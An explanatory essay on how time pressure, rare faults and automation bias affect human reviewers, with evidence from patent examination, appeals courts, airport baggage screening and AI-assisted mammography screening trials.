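The pattern within the drug study is more convincing than the size of the effect. Promotions made no detectable difference for patents on active ingredients, which have clearly defined chemical structures and are easier for examiners to search for. In the formula, these applications have a short τ, so losing some time should matter less. In 2010 the USPTO also gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the secondary patents it granted afterwards looked more valid. That change involved no promotion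 or new signing authority, so it is good evidence that time itself matters.

### Whether more time pays for itself

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office is right to remain "rationally ignorant" about most applications. Few patents matter enough to end up in court, so it may be cheaper to have judges examine those few closely than to pay examiners to do the same for hundreds of thousands.

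His calculation depended on guesses about what would happen if examiners had twice as long. Frakes and Wasserman replaced them with estimates.

| Effect of doubling examiners' time | Lemley's assumption | Frakes and Wasserman's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted | 10% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Litigation costs | 10% lower | 44% lower |
| Applicants' legal fees during examination | Double | No increase, possibly a saving |

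"Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office" estimates that doubling examiners' time would cost $660 million a year and bring $904 million in benefits. The benefits are $491 million from fewer lawsuits, $112 million from fewer challenges before the USPTO's appeal board, and $301 million in lower legal fees for applicants, who would have fewer rounds of argument with examiners.

The result depends on the legal fees, because without them the benefits come to $603 million, less than the cost. The estimates also attribute the whole difference between grades to time, although looser supervision may explain part of it. But the total leaves out much of the harm that invalid patents do without reaching court, such as higher prices and payments from firms that would rather buy a licence than fight. Including this harm could easily make the extra time worthwhile.

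The case for giving examiners more time is stronger for secondary drug patents. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that 50% more time would save more in litigation than it cost, and that one year of these longer reviews would bring cheaper generic drugs to market earlier by a combined 16.9 years. However, earlier competition reduces the reward for developing new drugs, so the net benefit depends on how many new drugs companies would then abandon.

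The agency itself also has reasons to prefer granting. It can never finally reject an application, because the applicant can always file again. *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman's study of 4.7 million applications, found that the USPTO granted more when it lacked the resources to meet demand, especially in fields where applicants often refile. Granted patents also bring in money. Wasserman told the Senate that in 2016 an examination cost about $4,200 on average, while even large companies paid only $1,600 for it. Fees that owners pay after approval covered much of the gap.

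Lemley's argument is reasonable where a later check catches the errors that matter, but the people who do that check can also run short of time.

### Appeals courts under a surge of cases

In 2002 the US Justice Department began to clear a backlog of some 56,000 deportation cases by simplifying its internal appeals. Many of the people who lost then turned to the federal appeals courts, mostly the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Both courts' caseloads rose by more than 40%. If every case took equal work, judges would have nearly 30% less time for each one.

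*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) examined what happened to civil appeals in those courts, such as contract and copyright disputes. In research on workload, a common problem is that a surge of new cases usually changes the mix of cases too. Studying civil appeals avoids this problem because they had nothing to do with immigration and their numbers followed much the same path as in other circuits, while the judges and their staff had more other work to do.

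Huang estimates that three years into the surge, the share of civil appeals in which the court overturned at least part of the original ruling was about 4 percentage points lower in both the Second and Ninth Circuits. Before the surge, the share was about 10% in the Second and 13% in the Ninth, so it fell by roughly a third. The rate stayed fairly flat in the other circuits.

An earlier shortage of judges had a similar effect. By 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 seats were vacant. Reversals fell as the vacancies accumulated and recovered once the Senate filled four of them. The judges' politics can't easily explain both changes, because the departures and the new appointments each increased the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents.

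Huang quotes judges on why upholding a ruling takes less work than reversing it. Ruggero Aldisert warned that courts may uphold some rulings because a reversal requires "a time-consuming, researched opinion". Patricia Wald said that time pressure leads courts to dismiss too many arguments because a party failed to raise them properly at the earlier stage. These dismissals usually favour the original decision, since the losing party has to show that something went wrong.

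The data don't identify individual judges, so Huang could not tell whether the judges decided differently or whether their clerks and staff passed on less information. It is also unclear how many of the missing reversals would have been correct. Appeals judges may deserve the last word partly because they have more time to think than trial judges. If they lose that advantage, they may be sensible to defer to trial judges more often, but then the parties get less protection from an appeal than they expect.

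A court can apply the same written legal standard more leniently than before, and its opinions will look the same, so the change would be hard to notice. Even insiders may miss it. In 1996, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, suggested that heavy caseloads were leaving more errors uncorrected. Ten years later he wrote that the courts had coped "relatively painlessly" and that he had no impression of falling quality.

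The courts' behaviour fits the rule that reviewers short of time choose the decision that takes less work. But upholding a ruling and granting a patent are both approvals, and both take less work than the alternative, so neither case can show whether haste increases refusals where refusing is easier.

### Less time and more AI at the patent office

The USPTO's backlog reached 838,000 applications in January 2025, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by Congress's audit agency. In October 2025 the office tightened examiners' targets. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) lists the changes:

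- Examiners now need 100% of their production target for a "fully successful" rating, up from 95%.
- The most senior grade, GS-15, has a target about 7% higher than before.
- Examiners get one extra hour for interviews per application, and need a supervisor's approval for more.
- They get an extra hour for reading an applicant's list of earlier publications only if it has at least 50 entries. Previously ten pages were enough.

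An examiner who exactly meets the new target has 5% less time per application than one who exactly met the old one. At GS-15, the two increases together cut the time by nearly 12%, about as much as a promotion did in Frakes and Wasserman's study. If their results still hold, a rough extrapolation suggests that a 5% cut would raise an examiner's grant rate by only about one percentage point. The new target may not affect examiners who already exceeded it.

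Examiners seem to respond to what the office gives them time for. Juristat, which sells patent analytics, reports in *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst a Changing USPTO* that second and later interviews used to make up roughly 33% of the total, and that their share dropped after the change.

The same plan also guards somewhat against careless approvals. Supervisors must now look over the first decision on every application a senior examiner handles, including any claims the examiner intends to allow. They must also review at least four decisions per examiner in depth each quarter, up from two. These checks make a weak approval riskier for the examiner, which should offset some of the pressure to grant. But they also give supervisors more to review, and supervisors can run short of time too.

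The office introduced AI search tools over the same period, announcing a pilot in October 2025 that searches for earlier publications before examination begins. The office's director, John Squires, told Congress in March 2026 that the search assistant supplies "a top ten list of prior art" before the examiner's first decision, according to Nixon Peabody's *USPTO extends AI driven prior art pilot* (2026). Robertson's *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* (2026) reports that officials said that month that examiners would get more advanced tools within weeks. By October the acting patents commissioner was saying that AI agents could shorten the review process to one year, according to Graham's *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (2026). The one-year figure presumably refers to the applicant's wait, since examiners spend only about 19 hours on an application.

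In principle these tools could reverse the pressure to approve. A good search tool shortens τ, and one that also drafts the argument for refusal reduces w. The drug study provides some indirect evidence for this, since promotions did less damage when the American examiner might have been able to see the European office's search report. But human experts produced that report, and an AI search may be worse. An anonymous reader commenting on IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) says examiners have repeatedly told managers that the AI search is ineffective. This is weak evidence, but the office has published little that would settle the matter.

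The office cut examiners' time while it was introducing AI, but it does not appear to have based the cuts on any measured saving. The October 2025 presentation doesn't mention AI tools, and the tools' wider release came months after the new targets. Whether examiners can now scrutinize each application more or less closely depends on how much work the tools save.

GAO concluded that the USPTO's effort to reduce its backlog puts examination quality at risk. MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention* reports that the heavier workload may also have led more examiners to leave. AI-assisted drafting could add to that workload, as the trade press suspected when applications surged in Japan, but there seems to be no reliable count of AI-drafted applications in the United States.

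No one has shown whether the new targets have changed how often examiners approve applications. The USPTO's overall allowance rate would be a poor measure of this because the office is adding many new examiners. In March 2026 it planned to hire about 900 that fiscal year and 1,100 the next. New examiners start in lower grades, where they get more time and grant fewer patents, so the overall rate could stay level or fall even if every experienced examiner became more lenient.

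## Why rare faults are missed more often, with evidence from airport screening

When faults become rare, reviewers tend to miss a larger share of them, even if they have as much time per item as before. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. They have studied it largely with airport security in mind, since almost none of the bags that screeners X-ray contain a gun or a bomb.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew attention to the effect in 2005. Their volunteers searched for targets in images somewhat like those a baggage screener sees. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

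In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran a similar experiment in which people looked for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. Before each set, participants read on the screen whether tools would be common or rare, and the experimenters had warned them not to start answering "no" automatically. The table shows the results for ten of the volunteers.

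| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% |

Training doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and other researchers reported it in newly trained American airport screeners in 2013. Radiologists show it too, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* (2022) found that trainees were as prone to it as novices.

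However, a 2003 experiment found that how common a disease was had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected it. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, are less likely to answer hastily than volunteers who spend under three seconds on a picture.

### Common faults and unusual ones

A particular kind of fault can also be rare even when faults in general are common. In the mobile game Airport Scanner, players search simulated X-rays of bags for 78 forbidden items. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them in only 27% of cases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases.

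Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed the game's data in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013) and reported that players' hit rate fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in an item's frequency.

Mitroff points out in Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) that half of the bags contained something forbidden, so the players can't have been lulled by a long run of harmless bags. However, they may have failed to recognise things they had hardly ever seen, and it is hard to tell from the game data whether they missed these items through lack of practice or low expectations. Either problem could cause someone reviewing AI-written code to keep finding the usual bugs but miss an unusual security flaw, even if the code has plenty of bugs.

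### Early stopping and stricter criteria

Researchers have two main explanations for the low-prevalence effect. People may stop searching sooner because they learn from repeated uneventful searches that a short look is enough. Or they may require stronger evidence before reporting a target, and so dismiss one they have looked straight at because they expect it to be harmless.

There is decent evidence that people stop searching early. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers answered about a quarter of a second faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. People also look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. But slowing people down has mostly failed to stop them from missing rare targets more often, as the critics of reading limits in radiology point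 out. Becker and colleagues report that using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at didn't help either.

The evidence for a stricter criterion is broader. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects didn't change consistently. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in criterion, which suggests publication bias, so the average shift is probably overestimated. Stopping a search early can also lower both hits and false alarms, so these results don't rule out early stopping.

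Some misses are only slips. Fleck and Mitroff let another ten volunteers press a key to reverse their previous answer. At 2% prevalence this group missed 27% of the tools at first, but 10% after corrections, the same share as at 10% prevalence. The search was easy, and people often realised at once that they had pressed the wrong key. An undo button is easy to add, but it would help less with a fault that the reviewer never noticed.

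### How strict a reviewer should be

Becoming stricter can be the right response to rare faults. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, gives a way to calculate how strict to be. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is, and that these impressions vary but are higher on average for faulty items than for sound ones. In the simplest version, the equal-variance model, the impressions of sound items and of faulty items follow normal distributions with the same spread.

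The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones. The criterion c is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer flags an item, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Then:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The reviewer should flag an item when accepting it has a higher expected cost than rejecting it. If p is the prevalence, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

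c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p) × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (p × cost of a miss)]

The table applies this to a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad.

| Prevalence | Best criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

At 1% prevalence, 10 items in a thousand are faulty. With the best criterion, the reviewer catches one of them and raises an average of about half a false alarm per thousand items, for a total of roughly 9.5 mistakes. Accepting everything unread would mean 10. With the old criterion of 0, the reviewer would catch about 8 faulty items but raise 157 false alarms. So if misses and false alarms are equally bad, a review of this quality is barely worth doing.

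Misses and false alarms are usually not equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the 99-to-1 odds that an item is sound, so the best criterion returns to 0 and the hit rate to 84%. But the 157 false alarms also return, about 19 for every fault caught. An organisation that tells its reviewers a miss is a disaster, then complains about how much sound work they send back, is asking them to use two different criteria.

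People raise their criterion, c, less than they should under the equal-cost formula. If the volunteers in the 2005 experiment were equally good at recognising targets throughout, the fall in their hit rate from 93% to 70% corresponds to a rise in c of 0.95. The same rise would lower the hit rate of the reviewer in the table from 84% to 52%, compared with 10% under the formula.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the formula gives a smaller shift for an easier search. The error rates in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment imply a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, though each estimate relies on only a handful of false alarms. Between 50% and 2% prevalence, c rose by 0.78, compared with the 1.04 given by the formula. These volunteers were already too strict at 50%, so even with the smaller shift they were somewhat stricter at 2% than the formula's optimum.

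Telling people that misses have serious consequences helps, but perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that unequal rewards for different targets improved people's detection of the rare ones. But when reward favoured one target and prevalence favoured another, prevalence had the stronger effect.

The equal-variance model also overestimates how far the hit rate should fall. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) estimates that impressions of images with threats vary about one and a half times as much as those of images without them, presumably because some threats are obvious and others nearly invisible. If impressions of faulty items vary that much, and the reviewer can still achieve 84% hits with 16% false alarms, the best hit rate when 1% of items are faulty is about 33%, because a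 strict reviewer still catches the obvious faults.

### How quickly screeners adapt, and how long they can work

Reviewers can adjust their criterion within an hour. Buser gave 71 professional screeners two hour-long tests a few weeks apart. Half the images contained a threat in one test and an eighth in the other. Although the screeners knew this in advance, they adjusted mainly through experience. Between the first 20 minutes and the next 20, they became less willing to report a threat in the test with fewer threats and more willing in the test with more, and then changed little.

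Buser designed the test to examine a European Union rule under which screeners may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, then must take a ten-minute break or switch to another job at the checkpoint. An airport security expert told Buser that the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance. In those experiments, people who monitor a screen for simple signals often get worse after 15 to 20 minutes. In Buser's test, the professional screeners' ability to recognise threats did not decline over the full hour. Those who took breaks every 20 minutes did no better than those who worked straight through, but they reported less distress.

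Buser then had 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to an hour at a stretch over four months. The airport's system inserts fictional threats into images of real bags to measure performance. The screeners' hit rate on these threats fell over a session only when they were checking many images per minute. (The coefficient printed for this result has the opposite sign, which is probably a misprint, since the text consistently describes a fall.) In an earlier study at another airport, the hit rate similarly fell by 2 percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners spent less than about 11 seconds on each image.

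Even at lower workloads, Buser's screeners sped up and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. They could stop whenever they felt tired, and did so after an average of 35 minutes, so they might have performed worse in compulsory hour-long sessions. Buser suggests that regulators consider a limit of 30 to 40 minutes, which seems reasonable as long as airports don't use the change to give each screener more bags to check.

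### Better AI can make its reviewers worse

If an AI system improves, the people who check its output see fewer faults and may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the share of faulty items falls from 10% to 2%, and reviewers respond as Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers did. In every 1,000 items, faults fall from 100 to 20, and missed faults from 19 to about 6. Missed faults therefore fall by about two-thirds, which is a clear improvement but smaller than the four-fifths fall in faults.

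If the organisation also produces five times as many items, it still has 100 faults, but the reviewers miss 31 of them instead of 19. This is true even if it hires enough people to keep the time per item constant. If it doesn't, the reviewers miss more faults because they also have less time for each item.

The decline in the reviewers' hit rate would be hard to detect from the rejection rate, which would fall from 8.3% to 1.4%. It would fall to 1.8% even if their hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

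These numbers come from young adults looking for pictures of tools, and real reviewers may respond less strongly. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts more when people learn after every item whether they were right. When faults are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that accepting was correct. People who review AI output seldom get such immediate feedback, and in tests with road hazards and images of blood cells, the shift disappeared without it. But Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers still missed more of the rare tools, even though they got no feedback.

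In some tasks the criterion moves the other way. When people classify items one at a time without feedback and one category becomes rare, they tend to widen it to include borderline cases. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious mistake might start objecting to trivial ones. This seems more likely when reviewers make a judgment, such as whether a paragraph is misleading, than when they search for a specific bug.

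One remedy is to make faults seem more common than they are. Becker and colleagues had volunteers search 250 real images, a tenth of which contained a target, and mixed in 50 images with known targets. After each known target, they told the volunteers whether they had found it. The volunteers' hit rate on the real targets rose. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind appeared among the known targets. Reviewers who practise on the mistakes of last year's model may therefore get little help in spotting new kinds of mistake.

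### Alarms that are usually false

Automated alarms are also less useful when faults are rare. Many airports use software that draws red frames around parts of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. In *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, David Huegli describes a test in which screeners worked with one of three simulated versions of this software.

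| Simulated system | Hit rate of the software | False-alarm rate of the software | Share of alarms that were right | Share of alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Standard, but active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were right. This is an understandable way to treat an unreliable warning, but it meant that with the standard system they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which often look like a harmless organic mass. Screeners and software together caught fewer bare explosives than the software would have caught alone. Screeners did dismiss false alarms more often than true ones, which spared many passengers a needless search.

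At a real checkpoint, an even smaller share of alarms would be right. Judging from the table, roughly 8% or 9% of the test images contained explosives. At airports the share is about 1–2%, and nearly all of those are fictional threats or covert tests. At that rate, only 4–8% of the standard software's alarms would be right. If screeners still followed alarms in proportion to their accuracy, they would dismiss nearly all of them, although this extrapolates well beyond the test.

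CASRA reports that in most countries, bags that set off an alarm go automatically to a second screener, who searches them by hand. Other countries let the person at the screen decide, because searching 20% of all bags by hand would take too long. CASRA recommends searching every bag that sets off an alarm when fewer than half of the alarms are correct, and thinks this is feasible without extra staff if the software flags about 5% of bags.

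Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) write in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* that computed tomography scanners, which produce three-dimensional images, are becoming more common at airports and could soon have false-alarm rates below 5%. Even then, most alarms would be false. With a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and explosives in 1–2% of images, only 14–25% of alarms would be correct.

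Alarms can also cause people to miss things the software isn't designed to find. Huegli and colleagues tested 99 professional screeners, who had up to 15 seconds per image to look for bombs, guns and knives. The simulated software was designed to detect only explosives. All its false alarms appeared on harmless bags for some screeners, while for others some or all appeared on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image.

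The screeners whose software made these misplaced alarms missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was smaller and less consistent, and all groups detected at least 90% of the bombs. The screeners recognised most of the misplaced alarms as wrong, so they weren't simply trusting the software. Huegli and colleagues think some screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm. The researchers expect the problem to be worse at real checkpoints, because threats are much rarer there than in the test, where 24% of images contained one.

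## How an AI verdict redirects attention, with evidence from mammography

When AI software marks some items as suspicious and others as safe, reviewers tend to look harder at the suspicious ones and less closely at those marked safe. This can help them catch more faults in the same time if the software is usually right, but when it is wrong, they may miss faults they would have found on their own. For example, some airport screeners missed knives when a false alarm appeared elsewhere in the bag.

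Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict even when available evidence contradicts it. It can lead a reviewer to act on a false alarm, or to pass a faulty item because the machine raised no alarm.

Breast screening provides the best evidence on both the benefits and the bias, because several countries have tried AI on large numbers of real patients. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and recall her for more tests if they suspect cancer. Screening finds cancer in roughly six of every 1,000 women.

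### Where radiologists look

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read with and without software that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 1 to 100. With the software, they looked at the area of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, while their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. They took about 30 seconds per woman either way.

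The radiologists also became more accurate. Given one woman with cancer and one without, the chance that they rated the first as more suspicious rose from 93% to 97%. Gommers suggests in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores helped radiologists move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, chose cases on which the AI was often wrong. Ten experienced British readers assessed 60 cases without AI, and again with AI six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The median reader caught 71% of those 14 without the AI, but 39% with it.

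The readers' eyes paused slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). But a 6% drop in pauses seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the hits. Some readers may have applied a stricter decision criterion, looking straight at a cancer and dismissing it because the software hadn't marked it.

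Readers' responses to the false alarms are also consistent with a stricter criterion. On 14 normal cases that the software had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 39% with the software and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* includes one of these cases. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they worked alone, but only two did with the software, although it displayed three marks. The highest score among the marks was 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

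A wrong AI verdict can also influence how people manage a patient after reading the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists judged simulated breast cases alongside wrong AI risk estimates. When they classified a case correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time.

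In both eye-tracking experiments, readers put less effort into areas that the software left unmarked. The readers in Gommers and colleagues' experiment benefited from this because the software was very good on their cases. Jeremy Wolfe, the vision scientist who studied rare targets, notes in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* that the software did better alone than the readers did with its help. Neither experiment can show how often AI is wrong in ordinary screening, where cancers are far rarer than in these test sets.

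### Tags and alerts in German screening

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a study of AI in routine screening at 12 German sites. They analysed 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from the company Vara, which employed some of the researchers. It worked as follows:

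1. The software scored every woman's scan and tagged those that looked clearly unsuspicious, about 57% of the total, as "normal". Radiologists could see the tag in their list before they opened the scan.
2. The radiologist read the scan. The software did not mark suspicious areas at this stage.
3. If the radiologist judged a scan normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked the area. The radiologist could then keep or change the verdict.
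4. If either of the two radiologists suspected cancer, they discussed the scan with a senior colleague and decided whether to recall the woman.

The tag and the alert affect attention differently because they appear at different times. Radiologists saw the tag before they looked at the mammogram, but they saw an alert only after giving their own opinion, so it could only make them look again. Eisemann and colleagues think the tag may usefully "exploit automation bias" by discouraging needless recalls.

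Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on scans with an alert. An alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their verdict for 1,077 of the women with alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recalls did not rise. The adjusted rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never cause harm, so the benefit to the women is less clear than the increase in detection.

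The adjustment matters because the AI group included more of the easy scans. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for scans tagged normal but returned to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer couldn't at first enlarge all four images together. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by accounting for the AI's tag and which radiologists had read each scan.

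Without the correction, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. Presumably, the radiologists who used the AI viewer most tended to recall more women anyway. The correction seems reasonable, and the results held up under several alternative methods, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

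### Cancers in scans tagged normal

If the tag makes radiologists less careful, they should find fewer of the cancers in scans that the software wrongly tags as normal. PRAIM allows a rough check, because the software also classified the control group's scans, but the radiologists reported on them in other software and didn't see the result. Eisemann and colleagues give the counts for both groups but don't compare the rates per 1,000 tagged scans, which can be calculated from the counts.

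| Scans the AI classified as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed by the radiologists as suspicious | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group found 20 cancers in these scans, 55% of the 36 they would have found at the control group's rate. The hit rate of Taib and colleagues' readers fell in almost the same proportion, from 71% to 39%, though with so few cancers the close match is partly luck. The true ratio in PRAIM could be anywhere from about 30% to 100%, so there may have been no loss.

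The way radiologists chose their software could also have produced the gap. A radiologist who noticed something worrying in a tagged scan may have switched to the usual viewer to examine and report it, which would have moved any cancer into the control group. Radiologists discussed about the same share of tagged scans in both groups and recalled slightly more women in the AI group, which doesn't suggest that they approved tagged scans automatically, but they could still have missed subtle cancers while flagging harmless oddities.

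Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, so it is unclear how much the tag shortened readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) gives a median of 25 seconds for ordinary readings in Norway in 2024. The median for tagged scans in Germany was 16 seconds, but this may partly reflect how easy those scans were. Average times were longer, at 39 seconds for tagged scans in Germany and 41 seconds for all scans in Norway.

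Tagging may also reduce detection by making cancers rarer among the scans a radiologist is reading. The AI viewer offered a list of only the tagged scans, so that radiologists could read them quickly one after another. In the control group, cancers were about 26 times rarer among the scans the AI classified as normal than among all scans. Radiologists reading such a list might miss more cancers because of the low-prevalence effect, even if they ignored the AI's opinion.

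Even if the whole gap is real, the radiologists missed 16 cancers among the tagged scans and found 204 after alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say the radiologists would have missed those 204 without the alerts, although the second radiologist might have caught some. If each radiologist took the median 16 seconds per scan, they spent nearly 1,400 hours on the AI group's tagged scans, or about 69 hours for each cancer they found. At 99 seconds each, the scans with alerts took about 61 hours in total, or 18 minutes per cancer.

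Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower. Recalls would fall because radiologists had recalled 1,905 women with tagged scans to find the 20 cancers.

These figures include only cancers that screening found. Some women with tagged scans probably had cancers that both radiologists and the software missed, and follow-up over two to three years should show how many.

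### Having fewer people read each scan

Two trials tested whether AI could reduce the number of readings. In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. It also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

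Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarises the final results, which Jessie Gommers and the other trial researchers published in January 2026.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

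Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening, are a useful test of lost scrutiny because many of them were missed at screening. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, which implies that about 88% of scans had one reader instead of two. Yet interval cancers were 12% less common in that group, although the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more.

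The rise in the hit rate probably overstates the benefit. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but screening found 1.4 more per 1,000 women in the AI group, and only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found between that screening and the next. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed. The trial didn't measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

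In the Spanish trial AITIC, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) applied two strategies in parallel to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the software cleared low-risk scans without anyone reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

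It also raised recalls by 14.8%, more than the trial's limit for calling the two strategies equivalent. Allegretto notes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed the same. If the radiologists had simply become more willing to recall women, that share would probably have fallen. The AI therefore seems to have helped them tell cancers from harmless findings.

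A 44% drop in readings probably saves less than 44% of reading time, because AI removes the easy scans, which radiologists already read faster. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening mammograms takes only 9% of radiologists' working time at Norway's breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save the annual work of about 3.3 full-time radiologists across the country.

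Assessing each recalled woman takes a radiologist about an hour. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if AI raised Norway's recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI saved. With the Norwegian figures, an increase like the one in AITIC would add only about 0.9 years of work, compared with roughly 4 years saved on reading.

### When the advice is wrong

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how far radiologists follow bad advice. As Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. They believed the rating shown beside each mammogram came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written it. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

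The last two columns below show how often a radiologist would be right overall if 30% or 5% of the suggestions were wrong, assuming their reactions to right and wrong suggestions stayed the same.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Overall, 30% wrong | Overall, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
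| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

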